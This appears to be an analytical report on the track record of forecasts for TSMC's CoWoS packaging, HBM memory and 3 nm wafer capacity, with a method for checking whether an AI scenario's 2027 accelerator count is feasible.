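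Solar power has a much longer forecasting record. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives, Mealy and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 model projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year, which left them in 2020 at about a quarter of the level the average projection implied. Thousands of projections can miss in the same direction for a decade when the forecasters share the same assumptions. That makes a lasting bias in CoWoS forecasts plausible, though CoWoS capacity mostly depends on one manufacturer's decisions, while solar costs depend on those of many.

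Errors in forecasts of total chip sales have followed the chip cycle, with overestimates going into the downturn and underestimates coming out of it. Each autumn the industry body World Semiconductor Trade Statistics forecasts the following year's sales. It forecast $601 billion for 2022, and sales were about $574 billion (a score of −0.05). It forecast $557 billion for 2023, and sales were about $527 billion (−0.06). It forecast $588 billion for 2024, and sales were about $628 billion (+0.07). Its forecast of $697 billion for 2025 was too low by more than 10%. CoWoS has not been through a downturn since 2023, so the record of CoWoS forecasts can't show how forecasters would do in one.

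## Finding out why the forecasts missed

The mid-2023 forecasts were too low mainly because nobody, including TSMC, expected so much demand. TSMC then found ways to add packaging capacity without waiting for new buildings. The later errors have more varied causes, and the evidence for some of them is circumstantial.

### Demand that outgrew TSMC's own estimate

At the Semicon Taiwan trade show in September 2026, TSMC's Cliff Hou said the company needed to buy far more tools to meet customers' 2026 demand than it had estimated at the end of 2025. The number had risen to 1.5 times that estimate within a quarter and to 1.9 times by July, according to UDN's *SEMICON／侯永清：AI需求劇增30年首見 台積電所需採購設備超預期* (2026). Even an analyst who had accurately reported TSMC's December plan would therefore have been far too low.

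Hou was counting tools for all of TSMC's factories, not only for CoWoS, and spending rose much less than the number of tools. The midpoint of TSMC's 2026 capital budget rose by only about 15% between January and July (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*, 2026), and TSMC left the budget unchanged in October. Chief executive C. C. Wei attributed part of the 15% to higher tool prices (TSMC, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

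The most likely explanation is that many of the extra tools will arrive in 2027, and TSMC will pay for them then. The CoWoS forecasts fit this. Forecasts for the end of 2026 rose only slightly during the year, from 120,000–130,000 wafers per month to a little over 130,000. Forecasts for the end of 2027 rose from KGI's 155,000 to the 227,000 reported in October, although part of that rise comes from comparing different sources.

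Doubling CoWoS capacity looked bold in 2023, when TSMC was openly unsure about demand. In July, Mark Liu, then its chairman, told analysts that the short-term "frenzy" could not be extrapolated and that TSMC could not predict whether demand would continue or flatten out the next year. TSMC had assumed in its model that AI processors would make up a certain percentage of data-centre processors, but had not yet fitted the model to actual data. On the same call, TSMC cut its forecast for 2023 revenue to a fall of about 10%, and one analyst asked whether there might be too much packaging capacity after 2024, according to Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023).

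Customers' requests are an unreliable guide to total demand. Wei said in July 2026 that he believed every customer's number, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If three chip designers each expect to win half of the same market, their requests add up to 150% of it. TSMC therefore estimates total demand itself, and checks the progress of the data centres where the chips will go. If it discounts the requests too heavily, it builds too little at first and has to revise its plan upwards, as in 2023 and 2026. Analysts who base their forecasts on the original plan then forecast too little capacity as well.

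### Finding floor space

According to t.media, Wei said on the first-quarter call of 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build. Hou said TSMC had 13 under construction in Taiwan and five or six abroad, compared with four or five at a time in the past. But TSMC has also found several ways to expand CoWoS without new buildings, so forecasters can't be fairly sure of capacity two years ahead just by counting construction sites.

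Chen and Shen's August 2024 forecast of 60,000 wpm for 2025 relied on the display-panel plant that TSMC had just bought from Innolux. Buying a plant is quicker than building a fab, but small-scale production there was not due until about 16 months after the purchase, too late to contribute much by December 2025. If TSMC did reach about 70,000 wpm by then, most of the growth must have come from other sites, and the forecast would have been too low even though the plant it relied on had barely opened.

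TSMC can also reassign space. The increase in KGI's March 2026 forecast depended on TSMC switching part of the second phase of AP7, its Chiayi site, from SoIC to CoWoS. KGI called the change likely, based on its own checks. The switch would ease two of the constraints KGI listed, land and construction, but TSMC would still have to find trained staff. It would also leave less room for SoIC, so adding KGI's new CoWoS figure to an older SoIC figure would count the same floor space twice.

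The third way is to pass work to other companies. Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that the OSATs are expanding. TSMC now reportedly plans to give them much more of the chip-on-wafer step. Tom's Hardware reports that GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, has agreed to make silicon interposers for CoWoS under a five-year, $2 billion contract, with production due to ramp up in the first half of 2028. Wei also welcomed Intel's competing EMIB-T packaging, because customers who use it can buy more of TSMC's logic wafers.

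All three ways tend to make earlier forecasts too low. Outsourcing can do this without changing TSMC's own capacity, so a forecast of TSMC's capacity can be right while a scenario that treats it as the whole industry's supply is too low.

Analysts can't see these shifts in advance from TSMC's capital budget, which groups packaging with testing, mask making and other items. That group gets about 10–20% of the budget, or $6–13 billion in 2026. Wei said the company moves money between wafer fabs and packaging according to where the bottleneck is.

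### What lead times limit

In July 2026, equipment makers' lead times were at least seven to nine months, according to Chen. Tom's Hardware reported in October that lead times had grown from three to six months to as long as eight. With an eight-month lead time, tools must be ordered by April to be in place by December, so a summer forecast for that December is partly a count of existing orders.

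| Time until the target date | What TSMC can still change | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Less than about eight months | Speed of installation, output from existing tools | Small; late tools make the forecast too high |
| Eight months to two years | Tool orders, use of existing buildings, outsourcing | Too low when demand keeps rising, too high when customers have overbooked |
| More than two to three years | New buildings as well | Open |

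The CoWoS record broadly fits this pattern. Errors were about twice as large for forecasts made more than 16 months ahead as for those made closer to the date. The mid-2023 forecasts for that December are an exception, since they were too low despite being made only four to six months ahead. Rush orders for tools may explain this. Patel and colleagues reported in July 2023 that TSMC was placing such orders to fill its new Zhunan plant, and with lead times of three to six months, some of the tools could have arrived by December.

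Equipment lead times make 2027 much less certain than 2026. When Chen wrote on 10 July, equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders among them. Tools ordered that day would arrive between February and April 2027, and suppliers feared that the wait would lead to late deliveries.

TSMC's chief financial officer said in July that the company expected no bottlenecks in its expansion because it prepares capacity with tool suppliers well in advance. On the same call, Wei said that testers, the machines that check finished chips, were in short supply. Both statements can be true if TSMC's plans already allow for the wait for testers. Nvidia's Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. At those rates, testers that could check 700 of the older chips in a day would check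 about 175–230 Blackwells or as few as 100 Rubins. A shortage of testers can therefore make a forecast of chip shipments too high even if the CoWoS capacity forecast behind it is right.

### Converting memory lines and qualifying the product

Memory makers can increase HBM supply by using DRAM lines that make other products, an option TSMC lacks. This requires TSV and stacking equipment but not a new wafer fab. TrendForce expected HBM to use about 250,000 of roughly 1.8 million DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2024. Increasing that by half would have taken 125,000 wafers a month from other products, or about 8% of the wafers they used. A forecast that counted only existing HBM lines would have been too low.

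The public evidence that conversion caused the low forecasts is indirect. William Blair estimates that HBM accounts for more than half of SK Hynix's wafers, a share the company could hardly have reached through new factories alone. That share also leaves it less capacity to convert. According to Epoch AI, customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the lithography machines to equip them.

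Qualification problems can make supply forecasts too high, as they did when Samsung's HBM3E reached Nvidia late. In March 2026, KGI reported that SK Hynix's HBM4 fell slightly short of Nvidia's latest standard and that redesigning the base die could delay shipments by about three months.

A delay of three months can remove much more than a quarter of a new product's first-year output. Suppose monthly output was due to rise steadily from zero at the start of January until the end of December. If the ramp starts three months late and climbs at the same rate, the year's output is:

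> (9 ÷ 12)² = 56% of the forecast

That is a signed log error of −0.58 for HBM4 from that supplier. The error for total HBM would be much smaller, because the supplier can keep making HBM3E in the meantime. Similarly, in its revision, KGI left its 2026 allocation of CoWoS among customers mostly unchanged but cut the Rubin share of Nvidia's CoWoS from over half to below half. A scenario that specified Rubins would have been too optimistic even if its totals for packaging and memory were right.

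Yields can raise or lower supply. Low yields held back early HBM3E supply, while better yields than planned helped Micron beat its shipment targets.

### Export controls and who received the memory

Chinese companies were major buyers of HBM in 2024. The US controls that followed effectively closed that market, and American chip designers took nearly all the supply in the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their demand was also growing quickly as they moved to chips with more memory, so the controls explain only part of the shift.

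Epoch AI's quarterly estimates suggest that the four big US designers at first made up for only part of the fall in HBM sales to other buyers. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025, sales to other buyers fell by about $1.7 billion while the four designers' purchases rose by about $0.7 billion, so total sales fell by about $1 billion. Chinese buyers had probably made some purchases early, in 2024, to build stockpiles, and some stacks may have gone into suppliers' inventory. We can't tell from sales figures whether output also fell, but the controls didn't remove any production lines.

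The export controls should therefore matter little to forecasts of total HBM output. Forecasts of the memory available to American designers were too high for 2024 if they counted all of that year's output, because China bought part of it. For 2025, they were too low if they assumed China would keep its share, though it is unclear by how much, because stacks made for Chinese customers may not have suited the newest accelerators.

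### The overestimates of late 2024

The high forecasts for the end of 2025 came just before TSMC's expansion seemed to falter. One possible reason they missed is that forecasters treated equipment orders as output. MoneyDJ cited TSMC's additional orders when it raised its figures in October 2024. But a tool adds no capacity until it has been delivered, installed in a finished cleanroom and qualified.

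Delays of about three to five months would be enough to explain the errors. If capacity had been on course to rise steadily from 37,500 wpm at the end of 2024 to Commercial Times's forecast of 90,000 a year later, it would have passed 70,000 in mid-August. A delay of between four and five months would have moved that point to the end of the year, matching the outcome. The same calculation gives a delay of about three months for MoneyDJ's 80,000 and about five for the middle of Citi's range. Delays of that length are plausible, but the arithmetic doesn't prove that they happened.

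Overbooking is a better-supported explanation, because TrendForce blamed it in March 2025 for an adjustment to TSMC's capacity. Customers who fear a shortage have good reason to request more than they need. Forecasts that add up these requests will be too high, and the requests shrink once supply looks safer.

Customers were also moving from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L. Industry insiders cited by TMTPost (2025) said that this did not reduce orders overall and that CoWoS-L capacity was still insufficient. The switch can make forecasts too high or too low. TSMC reportedly had about 20,000 wpm of CoWoS-S capacity and 10,000–15,000 of CoWoS-L at the end of 2024. Converting 10,000 wpm of CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L would leave the total unchanged. A forecaster who heard only about the new CoWoS-L lines would overestimate the total by 10,000 wpm, and one who heard only about the cancelled CoWoS-S orders would underestimate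 it by the same amount. There is no direct evidence that this mistake inflated any of the high forecasts.

In January 2025, rumours spread that Nvidia was cutting its CoWoS orders. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and TSMC's Wei replied that orders were growing, according to The Bamboo Works' *TSMC profits from AI development no matter which way political winds blow*. TMTPost attributes TSMC's denial to Mark Liu, but Wei was chairman by then. In April, Chen and Li's *TSMC denies Intel tie-up, announces CoWoS capacity doubling for 2025 AI boom* reported that TSMC still planned to double CoWoS capacity that year.

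Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's use of CoWoS rose from 187,000 wafers in 2024 to 377,000 in 2025, which supports the denials. Yet the rumours may also have been partly true. If a customer first asks for three times the previous year's wafers and then settles for double the previous year's number, it has cut its request by a third but still doubled its purchases. That would fit both TrendForce's account of overbooking and the executives' statements.

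From December 2024 to summer 2025, forecasters were cautious and set figures for 2026 that now look too low. The rumours, whatever their origin, came early in that period.

### When the shortage was supposed to end

In July 2023 Wei expected the tightness to ease towards the end of 2024, and SemiAnalysis expected GPU shortages to last through the second quarter of that year. In September Liu expected relief in a year and a half, or around March 2025, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC* reported. Yet in July 2026 Wei said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". (The phrase "extremely tight" in Wang's headline isn't in TSMC's transcript, but the meaning is similar.)

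The shortage outlasted these forecasts, even though TSMC built more than most forecasters expected, because demand also grew far more than expected and roughly kept pace with supply. Liu said in 2023 that TSMC was trying to support about 80% of its customers' needs. Liberty Times put capacity at 10,000 wafers per month that August, so customers wanted about 12,500. Demand in 2026 can be estimated the same way, by combining the 10–20% shortfall reported that summer with Goldman Sachs's average capacity for the year.

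| | Late summer 2023 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity, wpm | 10,000 | 106,000 | 10.6-fold |
| Share of demand met | About 80% | 80–90% | – |
| Implied demand, wpm | 12,500 | 118,000–132,000 | 9- to 11-fold |

Supply grew about tenfold, but a similar proportion of demand remained unmet. The demand figures are rough because customers may be asking for more than they would buy, and because the press reports don't define the shortfall.

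Liu's forecast would have been reasonable if demand had no more than doubled, because TSMC was planning at the time to double capacity to roughly 25,000–29,000 wpm by the end of 2024. Linear interpolation between the year-end estimates puts capacity at about 46,000 wpm in March 2025, and the four largest designers were using nearly all of it. Demand had therefore grown at least 3.6-fold since Liu's interview. Underestimating this growth caused two errors. TSMC responded to the demand by building more than it had planned, so the supply forecasts were too low. Demand still exceeded the new capacity, so the shortage lasted longer than forecast.

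Liu's date was still more accurate than it looks. According to Epoch AI, the packaging bottleneck eased during 2025, and the four designers' share of CoWoS capacity fell from 99% in the first quarter to 83% in the second, almost exactly 18 months after his interview. But CoWoS-L stayed tight and memory became the main constraint, so buyers of accelerators would have noticed little relief. The finding that packaging eased also depends on the weak estimate of capacity at the end of 2025. If TSMC had only about 61,000 wpm by then, its lines were full on average that year.

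TSMC has since become less willing to give a date for the end of the shortage. When an analyst asked in July 2026 whether supply would still be short at the end of 2027, Wei said he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but wasn't sure whether it would dip before then. His answer doesn't support a forecast that treats the shortage as permanent.

### What the forecasters stood to gain

TSMC has reasons to be cautious in public. Investors like guidance that the company can beat, and idle tools cost it money. A reputation for scarce capacity also helps it raise prices and win early commitments. These motives would lead TSMC to guide low on capacity and describe demand as strong, which is roughly what it has done. But TSMC also underestimated its own need for tools, which gained it nothing, so its low guidance may not have been tactical.

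Brokers earn money when clients trade, and a changed forecast gives clients a reason to trade. But a broker that gets capacity badly wrong loses credibility with those clients. In its March note, KGI raised both its capacity forecast and its target price for TSMC, and disclosed that KGI group members may hold the securities mentioned. It also listed oversupply from aggressive expansion among the risks.

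The unnamed suppliers quoted in the trade press are harder to judge. An equipment maker benefits if investors expect large orders, but it also knows what TSMC has asked it to deliver. It knows less about whether the building will be ready, whether TSMC has placed competing orders elsewhere, or whether the customer behind the order will cut back, so even an honest supplier could give a figure that is too high.

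If these incentives were the main cause of error, each group should have missed in the same direction every year, but the brokers missed in both directions. JP Morgan was too low for 2024, Citi was too high for 2025, and Morgan Stanley looks slightly too low for 2026. Three forecasts are too few to rule out a bias, but the direction of the errors changed with expected demand, while the brokers' incentives stayed much the same.

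## Using the record to check a scenario's chip numbers

AI scenarios usually state how much computing power the world adds each year. Checking such a number against forecasts of packaging and memory takes six steps:

1. Divide the computing power added in the year by that of one accelerator to get a number of chips.
2. Convert the chips into CoWoS wafers, gigabytes of HBM and logic wafers.
3. Find the latest forecasts of each input for that year, and put them on the same basis as the scenario.
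4. Widen each forecast by the errors of past forecasts at the same horizon.
5. Test each input separately. The input that allows the fewest chips sets the limit.
6. Report a graded verdict with its date.

Three grades are enough for a scenario's chip numbers: within the forecast, above the forecast but within past error, and outside past error. A number outside past error is still possible, but supply would have to beat the forecast by more than it has beaten any comparable forecast so far.

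### From computing power to parts

A scenario might have the world add 200 million H100-equivalents in 2027, using accelerators with two large logic dies. If each accelerator equals five H100s in computing power, the scenario needs 40 million of them. That number depends heavily on the computing power assumed per accelerator. Google's TPUs averaged about 2.5 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, and at that level the scenario would need 80 million chips.

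With 15 packages per CoWoS wafer, a packaging yield of 95% and 288 GB of HBM per chip, the 40 million accelerators need:

> 40 million ÷ (15 × 0.95) = 2.81 million CoWoS wafers
>
> 40 million × 288 GB ÷ 0.95 = 12.1 billion GB of HBM

The memory figure matches Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia's B300. The assumed yield is slightly high for two-die Nvidia chips, which need the lower-yielding CoWoS-L. At a 90% yield, the scenario would need 2.96 million wafers.

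Epoch AI calculates packages per wafer separately for each chip. It lays out the logic dies and the HBM stacks, counting each stack as 11 × 11 mm, and works out how many of the resulting rectangles fit on a wafer with a 3 mm unusable edge. For example, a package with two 26 × 31 mm dies and four HBM stacks along each of two opposite sides needs about 52 × 53 mm. With a margin of 1–2 mm on every side, 15 to 17 of these packages fit on a wafer.

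Fifteen per wafer is therefore reasonable for a package the size of Blackwell's, but too high for the largest interposers planned for 2026, because at most 14 of those fit by area alone. Forecasts for 2027 imply an even lower number. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) projects shipments of 26 million high-end cloud accelerators, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them, or 22.3 million. Dividing by the 2.165 million CoWoS wafers DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to want gives 10.3 accelerators per wafer. Some of those wafers are for other products, so the number for accelerators alone is somewhat higher.

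### Testing the packaging

In July 2026 Chen reported that TSMC would reach at least 200,000 wpm in 2027. If capacity rises steadily from 130,000 wpm at the end of 2026 to 200,000 a year later, it averages 165,000, or 1.98 million wafers for the year. At 15 packages per wafer and 95% yield, that is about 28 million chips. On this estimate alone, the scenario would not be feasible.

Past forecast errors can change the verdict. They mostly measure December rates, so they apply to Chen's forecast of 200,000 wafers per month (wpm) and not directly to the year's total. If its rate rose steadily, TSMC would need to reach about 338,000 wpm by December to process 2.81 million wafers in 2027, which would be an error of +0.52 on Chen's forecast. That is within the range of past errors at a similar distance, since Chen's figure dates from 17 months before the target date and the eight scored forecasts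 made 16–21 months ahead had errors from −0.13 to +0.88.

| Error applied to the July forecast | December 2027, wpm | Wafers in 2027 | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.13 (lowest of the eight) | 176,000 | 1.83 million | 26 million |
| 0 | 200,000 | 1.98 million | 28 million |
| +0.29 (average) | 267,000 | 2.38 million | 34 million |
| +0.41 (second highest) | 301,000 | 2.59 million | 37 million |
| +0.52 (what the scenario needs) | 338,000 | 2.81 million | 40 million |
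| +0.88 (highest) | 482,000 | 3.67 million | 52 million |

Any scenario with 28–52 million chips is above the July forecast but within the range of past forecast errors. For scenarios above 37 million, that classification depends on a single past forecast, which DIGITIMES made in June 2023.

The result is different with a newer forecast, which puts the scenario outside the range of past errors. On 1 December 2026 DIGITIMES expected TSMC to have 220,000 wpm at the end of 2027, according to UDN (聯合新聞網)'s *研調估2027半導體產值破2兆美元 台積電市占衝71.3%*. That gives 2.10 million wafers and 30 million chips. The scenario would need an error of +0.43, while the six past forecasts made 12–14 months ahead had errors from −0.31 to +0.07. Four of those six were for the same year, so it is safer to allow an error of 0.31 in either direction. Even then, the upper limit is 37 million chips, which is below the scenario's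 number.

The choice of forecaster matters much less than the number of chips assumed per wafer. The Swiss bank UBS expects TSMC to have 180,000 wpm at the end of 2027, and Tom's Hardware gave a target of 227,000. Using the higher figure raises the result from 27 million chips to 31 million. If each wafer instead yields the 10.3 finished accelerators implied by DIGITIMES's forecasts, rather than 15 packages, the scenario would need 3.9 million wafers, and TSMC would have to reach 517,000 wpm by December. The gap between that figure and either the July or the December forecast is larger than past forecast errors.

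Timing also makes the scenario's chip numbers harder to reach, because chips that ship in 2027 use packaging capacity from roughly November 2026 to October 2027. Counting those months instead of calendar 2027 lowers the July forecast's total from 1.98 million wafers to 1.84 million, which is enough for 26 million chips.

### Other products and other packagers

Some CoWoS wafers go to server processors instead of accelerators. AMD's next server processor, Venice, will need about 270,000 wafers in 2027, up from 50,000 in 2026, according to Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027*. If TSMC packaged all of them, it would have 1.83 million of its 2.10 million wafers left, enough for 26 million accelerators. If outside companies packaged half, TSMC would have enough left for 28 million. UDN reports that AMD and Nvidia both plan to split their server processors between TSMC and outside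 packagers, so the right number is probably between 26 million and 28 million, before also deducting the wafers for Nvidia's Vera processor.

These deductions don't apply to the 10.3 accelerators per wafer. DIGITIMES's wafer total already includes other products, so subtracting the processors again would count them twice.

If the scenario counts chips from outside packagers, the capacity forecast has to include those packagers too. UBS expects industry capacity to grow from 160,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 270,000 a year later, according to 聯合新聞網's *ASIC、CPU推動CoWoS產能擴張 瑞銀按讚11台廠*. That is 2.58 million wafers over 2027, or 37 million accelerators if all the wafers were used for them. But DIGITIMES expects ASE and Amkor to receive orders for 466,000 wafers of CoWoS-like packaging in 2027, mainly because of server processors. Subtracting those leaves 2.11 million wafers, or 30 million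 accelerators, about the same as for TSMC alone.

On this industry-wide basis, the scenario implies an error of about +0.36 in UBS's forecast, which was made about 15 months ahead. Three of the eight past forecasts made 16–21 months ahead had errors above +0.36, but none of the six made 12–14 months ahead did. These past forecasts were all for TSMC, so they are a poor guide to errors for the whole industry.

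Intel's EMIB packaging adds a little capacity. Investors estimate that its EMIB-T version will have capacity equivalent to 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營*. Even if Intel sustained that rate all year, it could package at most 3.4 million accelerators.

### Testing the memory

The HBM test works best in gigabits because prices are changing quickly. TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise 121% in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%*. A dollar forecast made before that rise would make the scenario's memory look far less attainable than it is.

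Combining two firms' figures gives a forecast of volume. Chiam and colleagues equate 55,390 million gigabits with roughly 14% of 2026 DRAM demand, which puts the total at about 396 billion gigabits. TrendForce expects HBM to make up 9% of DRAM bits in 2026 and 13% in 2027, according to its memory-market site DRAMeXchange. Nine percent of 396 billion is 36 billion, close to the 35 billion of HBM demand that Chiam and colleagues imply elsewhere. For 2027, TrendForce expects the supply of DRAM bits to grow 24%, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *2027科技產業大預測／DRAM 供給緊張延續 產品開發傾向高頻寬方案*. The estimate for 2027 is then:

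> 396 billion Gb × 1.24 × 13% = 64 billion Gb, or 8.0 billion GB

At 288 GB per chip and 95% packaging yield, this is enough for 26 million accelerators. That estimate may be too high, because the 13% could be HBM's share at the end of the year. If its share averages 11% over the year, there is enough for 22 million.

The scenario needs 97 billion gigabits of memory, which would mean a forecast error of +0.42. Few past volume forecasts are available for comparison. TrendForce's *HBM Supply Bit Estimated at 105% YoY in 2024* (2023), dated 28 July, has the closest forecast horizon, and its error was between +0.38 and +0.56. Micron's September 2024 forecast for 2025 had a smaller volume error, about +0.29, since Micron expected HBM to be 6% of DRAM bits and DRAMeXchange now puts it at 8% at the end of 2025. The scenario's memory is therefore above the forecast but within the range of past errors,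 though only because that range includes forecasts made in 2023.

Limits on factory capacity also give reason to doubt it. *2028년 HBM 벌써 동났다?* (박, 2026) reports that an analyst at the Korean broker Meritz expects new investment to raise memory output only from mid-2028 or later. Any extra HBM in 2027 would mostly have to come from lines that make ordinary DRAM. TrendForce already expects HBM to take 30% of DRAM wafers by the end of 2027, and a Samsung executive gave nearly the same figure, according to *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧* (卜). The scenario would need about 46%, which would cut the wafers left for other DRAM by almost a quarter.

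Meritz also found that Broadcom, Nvidia, Google and AMD planned to buy a combined 95–100 billion gigabits of HBM in 2028, which is as much as the scenario needs in 2027. Those plans may overstate demand, because Broadcom helps design Google's chips and both companies may be asking for the same memory. Market researchers cited by Meritz expected the total HBM market to be about 55 billion gigabits in 2028, less than the estimate above for 2027, so forecasters disagree widely even about the baseline.

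The scenario's author could assume smaller stacks, which would reduce the memory each chip needs. TrendForce reports that chip designers are considering eight-layer stacks for 2027 instead of the planned twelve-layer ones, so that the same supply of bits can go into more chips. The designers would pay about 10–20% more per gigabit.

| HBM per accelerator | Accelerators that 8.0 billion GB can supply | Error the scenario needs |
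|---|---|---|
| 192 GB (eight layers instead of twelve) | 39 million | +0.01 |
| 288 GB | 26 million | +0.42 |
| 384 GB (TrendForce's figure for Rubin Ultra) | 20 million | +0.71 |

A checker who assumes 288 GB per chip could therefore reject a scenario that would be feasible if designers used less memory per chip. But chips with less memory may do less useful work, even if their H100-equivalents are unchanged, since H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic performance.

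### Finding the input that runs out first

Making accelerators takes memory and logic dies as well as packaging capacity. If TSMC did reach 338,000 wpm, it could package 40 million chips, but there would be memory for only 26 million at 288 GB each, and nearly a million wafers of packaging capacity would go unused.

Logic wafers could set an even lower limit. Zeng (2026) reported in *Foundry 2.0* in March that TSMC had raised its 3 nm capacity target to 165,000 wafers a month. DIGITIMES's December forecast is 257,000 a month at the end of 2027. If the March target is for the end of 2026, a steady rise to the DIGITIMES figure gives 2.53 million wafers in 2027. SemiAnalysis expects AI products to take 86% of that year's output, or about 2.18 million wafers.

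The number of accelerators per logic wafer is uncertain. If a 3 nm wafer yields 28 good large dies, as Epoch AI estimates for the H100 on an older process, it supplies enough for 14 two-die chips, or 13.3 after packaging losses. The 2.18 million wafers would then be enough for 29 million accelerators. But Chiam and colleagues calculate that 109,000 wafers would make about 0.7 million of Nvidia's Rubin chips, or 6.4 per wafer. At that rate, the limit would fall to 14 million. Their ratio may be lower because it includes wafers for the processors and switches that go with each Rubin.

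Moving some dies to TSMC's 2 nm process would help. DIGITIMES expects 2 nm capacity of 180,000 wafers per month at the end of 2027, and AMD already plans to use the process for the MI400's main computing dies. A scenario should therefore specify the process its chips use.

| Input | Forecast for 2027 | Accelerators it allows | Verdict on 40 million, 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS at TSMC, 15 packages per wafer | 2.10 million wafers | 30 million, before deducting other products | Outside past error |
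| HBM, 288 GB per chip | 64 billion Gb | 26 million | Above forecast but within past error |
| 3 nm wafers for AI | 2.18 million wafers | 14–29 million | Above forecast; too few past forecasts to grade |

Forecasts available as of 1 December 2026 support at most about 26 million accelerators of this type. The scenario assumes 40 million, and that gap is larger than the errors in past packaging forecasts. DIGITIMES also forecasts 26 million accelerators for 2027, but the match is partly a coincidence because its total includes smaller chips with less memory.

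The three tests are not independent. Strong demand leads TSMC and the memory makers to expand together, and in mid-2023 forecasters underestimated CoWoS and HBM by similar factors. If a checker gives each input a 20% chance of reaching the scenario's level, multiplying the three chances gives less than 1%. But if the same surge in demand would lift all three inputs, the chance of them all reaching that level could be close to 20%.

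### Ceilings and fixed correction factors

Treating a forecast as a ceiling can lead a checker to reject an accurate scenario. In June 2023 DIGITIMES expected TSMC to have CoWoS capacity of 11,000 wafers per month at the end of that year and about 15,550 at the end of 2024. A steady rise between those levels gives about 159,000 wafers for 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone used 187,000.

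The same thing would have happened with DIGITIMES's June 2025 forecast for 2026, which is 26% below Goldman Sachs's current figure for that year. DIGITIMES expected export restrictions to reduce sales to China.

The opposite mistake is to raise every forecast by a fixed factor. The six forecasts from mid-2023 had an average error of +0.37, so a checker might have multiplied all later ones by 1.45. This would have raised MoneyDJ's October 2024 forecast for the end of 2025 from 80,000 wpm to 116,000, about 65% more than the 70,000 that TSMC probably reached. Citi's November 2024 forecast would have become 138,000, nearly twice the outcome.

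The same factor would have worked well again by June 2025, raising DIGITIMES's forecast for the end of 2026 from 88,000 to 127,000. Forecasts need correcting only at some times, and nobody has shown how to identify those times in advance. Until someone does, a checker should widen the forecast's range in both directions without moving its centre.

The memory market also shows why a scenario should allow for results below forecast. In November 2018 World Semiconductor Trade Statistics forecast that memory revenue would fall 0.3% in 2019, and it fell 32.6%, according to Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*. That is an error of about −0.39 at a horizon of 13 months. The error reflects falling prices as well as volume, but the CoWoS record since 2023 doesn't include a slump like that.

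### What the scenario's author could have known

Whether a scenario's chip number was reasonable when the author wrote it depends on the forecasts available at the time. For a scenario published in July 2026, the fair comparison is the 200,000 wafers per month reported that month. A figure of 40 million accelerators was above that forecast, but the gap was within the range of past errors in packaging forecasts. Checking whether the same figure is plausible now requires the December forecast, which puts it outside that range. DIGITIMES published that forecast five months after the scenario, so it doesn't make the author's original judgment worse.

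The same rule applies to the error ranges. A checker judging a scenario from August 2025 can use forecast errors for the end of 2024, because estimates of that outcome already existed, but not errors for the end of 2026, which did not exist yet. Suppose the scenario assumed 130,000 wpm at the end of 2026, while DIGITIMES was quoting about 100,000 for the same date. The gap is +0.26, the same as JP Morgan's error for the end of 2024 at a similar horizon, so the scenario was within the range of past errors when it appeared.

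Later forecasts can't show that an author had foresight either. An author who wrote 130,000 in August 2025 without giving a reason may just have guessed well. The checker should record and date both verdicts.

### Why the errors don't extend to 2030

The record can't show how a one-year forecast error grows over several years, because it covers only four target years and its errors changed direction. If forecasts miss by 0.30 (in natural-log units) every year in the same direction, the misses add up to 1.20 over four years, a factor of 3.3, and the highest plausible outcome is 11 times the lowest. If each year's miss is independent of the others, the errors partly cancel, the total is about 0.60, and the highest plausible outcome is only 3.3 times the lowest.

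The record also doesn't show that errors grow steadily with the forecast horizon, since forecasts made 24–28 months ahead missed by slightly less on average than those made 16–21 months ahead. None of the scored CoWoS forecasts looked more than 28 months ahead, and beyond two or three years TSMC can also change its plans for new buildings.

The conversions will also change by 2030. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* (2026) expects the average memory in a custom AI chip to rise almost fivefold by 2028. Product plans can also shift within months. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra to have about four times Rubin's memory. TrendForce's June figure was only a third more than Rubin's 288 GB, though the two firms may define one GPU differently.

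CoWoS wafer forecasts for 2030 could also miss a growing share of accelerators, even if the forecasts are accurate, because some accelerators may use other packaging. Google plans to use Intel's EMIB-T for a TPU in the first half of 2028, and TSMC is developing CoPoS, which replaces round wafers with rectangular panels. TrendForce expects Nvidia's Feynman generation to be the first to use CoPoS, with full production in 2028–2029.

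A slump could also come before then. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the memory shortage to ease markedly in 2027 and the chip market to pull back in 2029 (Chiang, 2026). TrendForce and Meritz expect memory to stay tight for longer.

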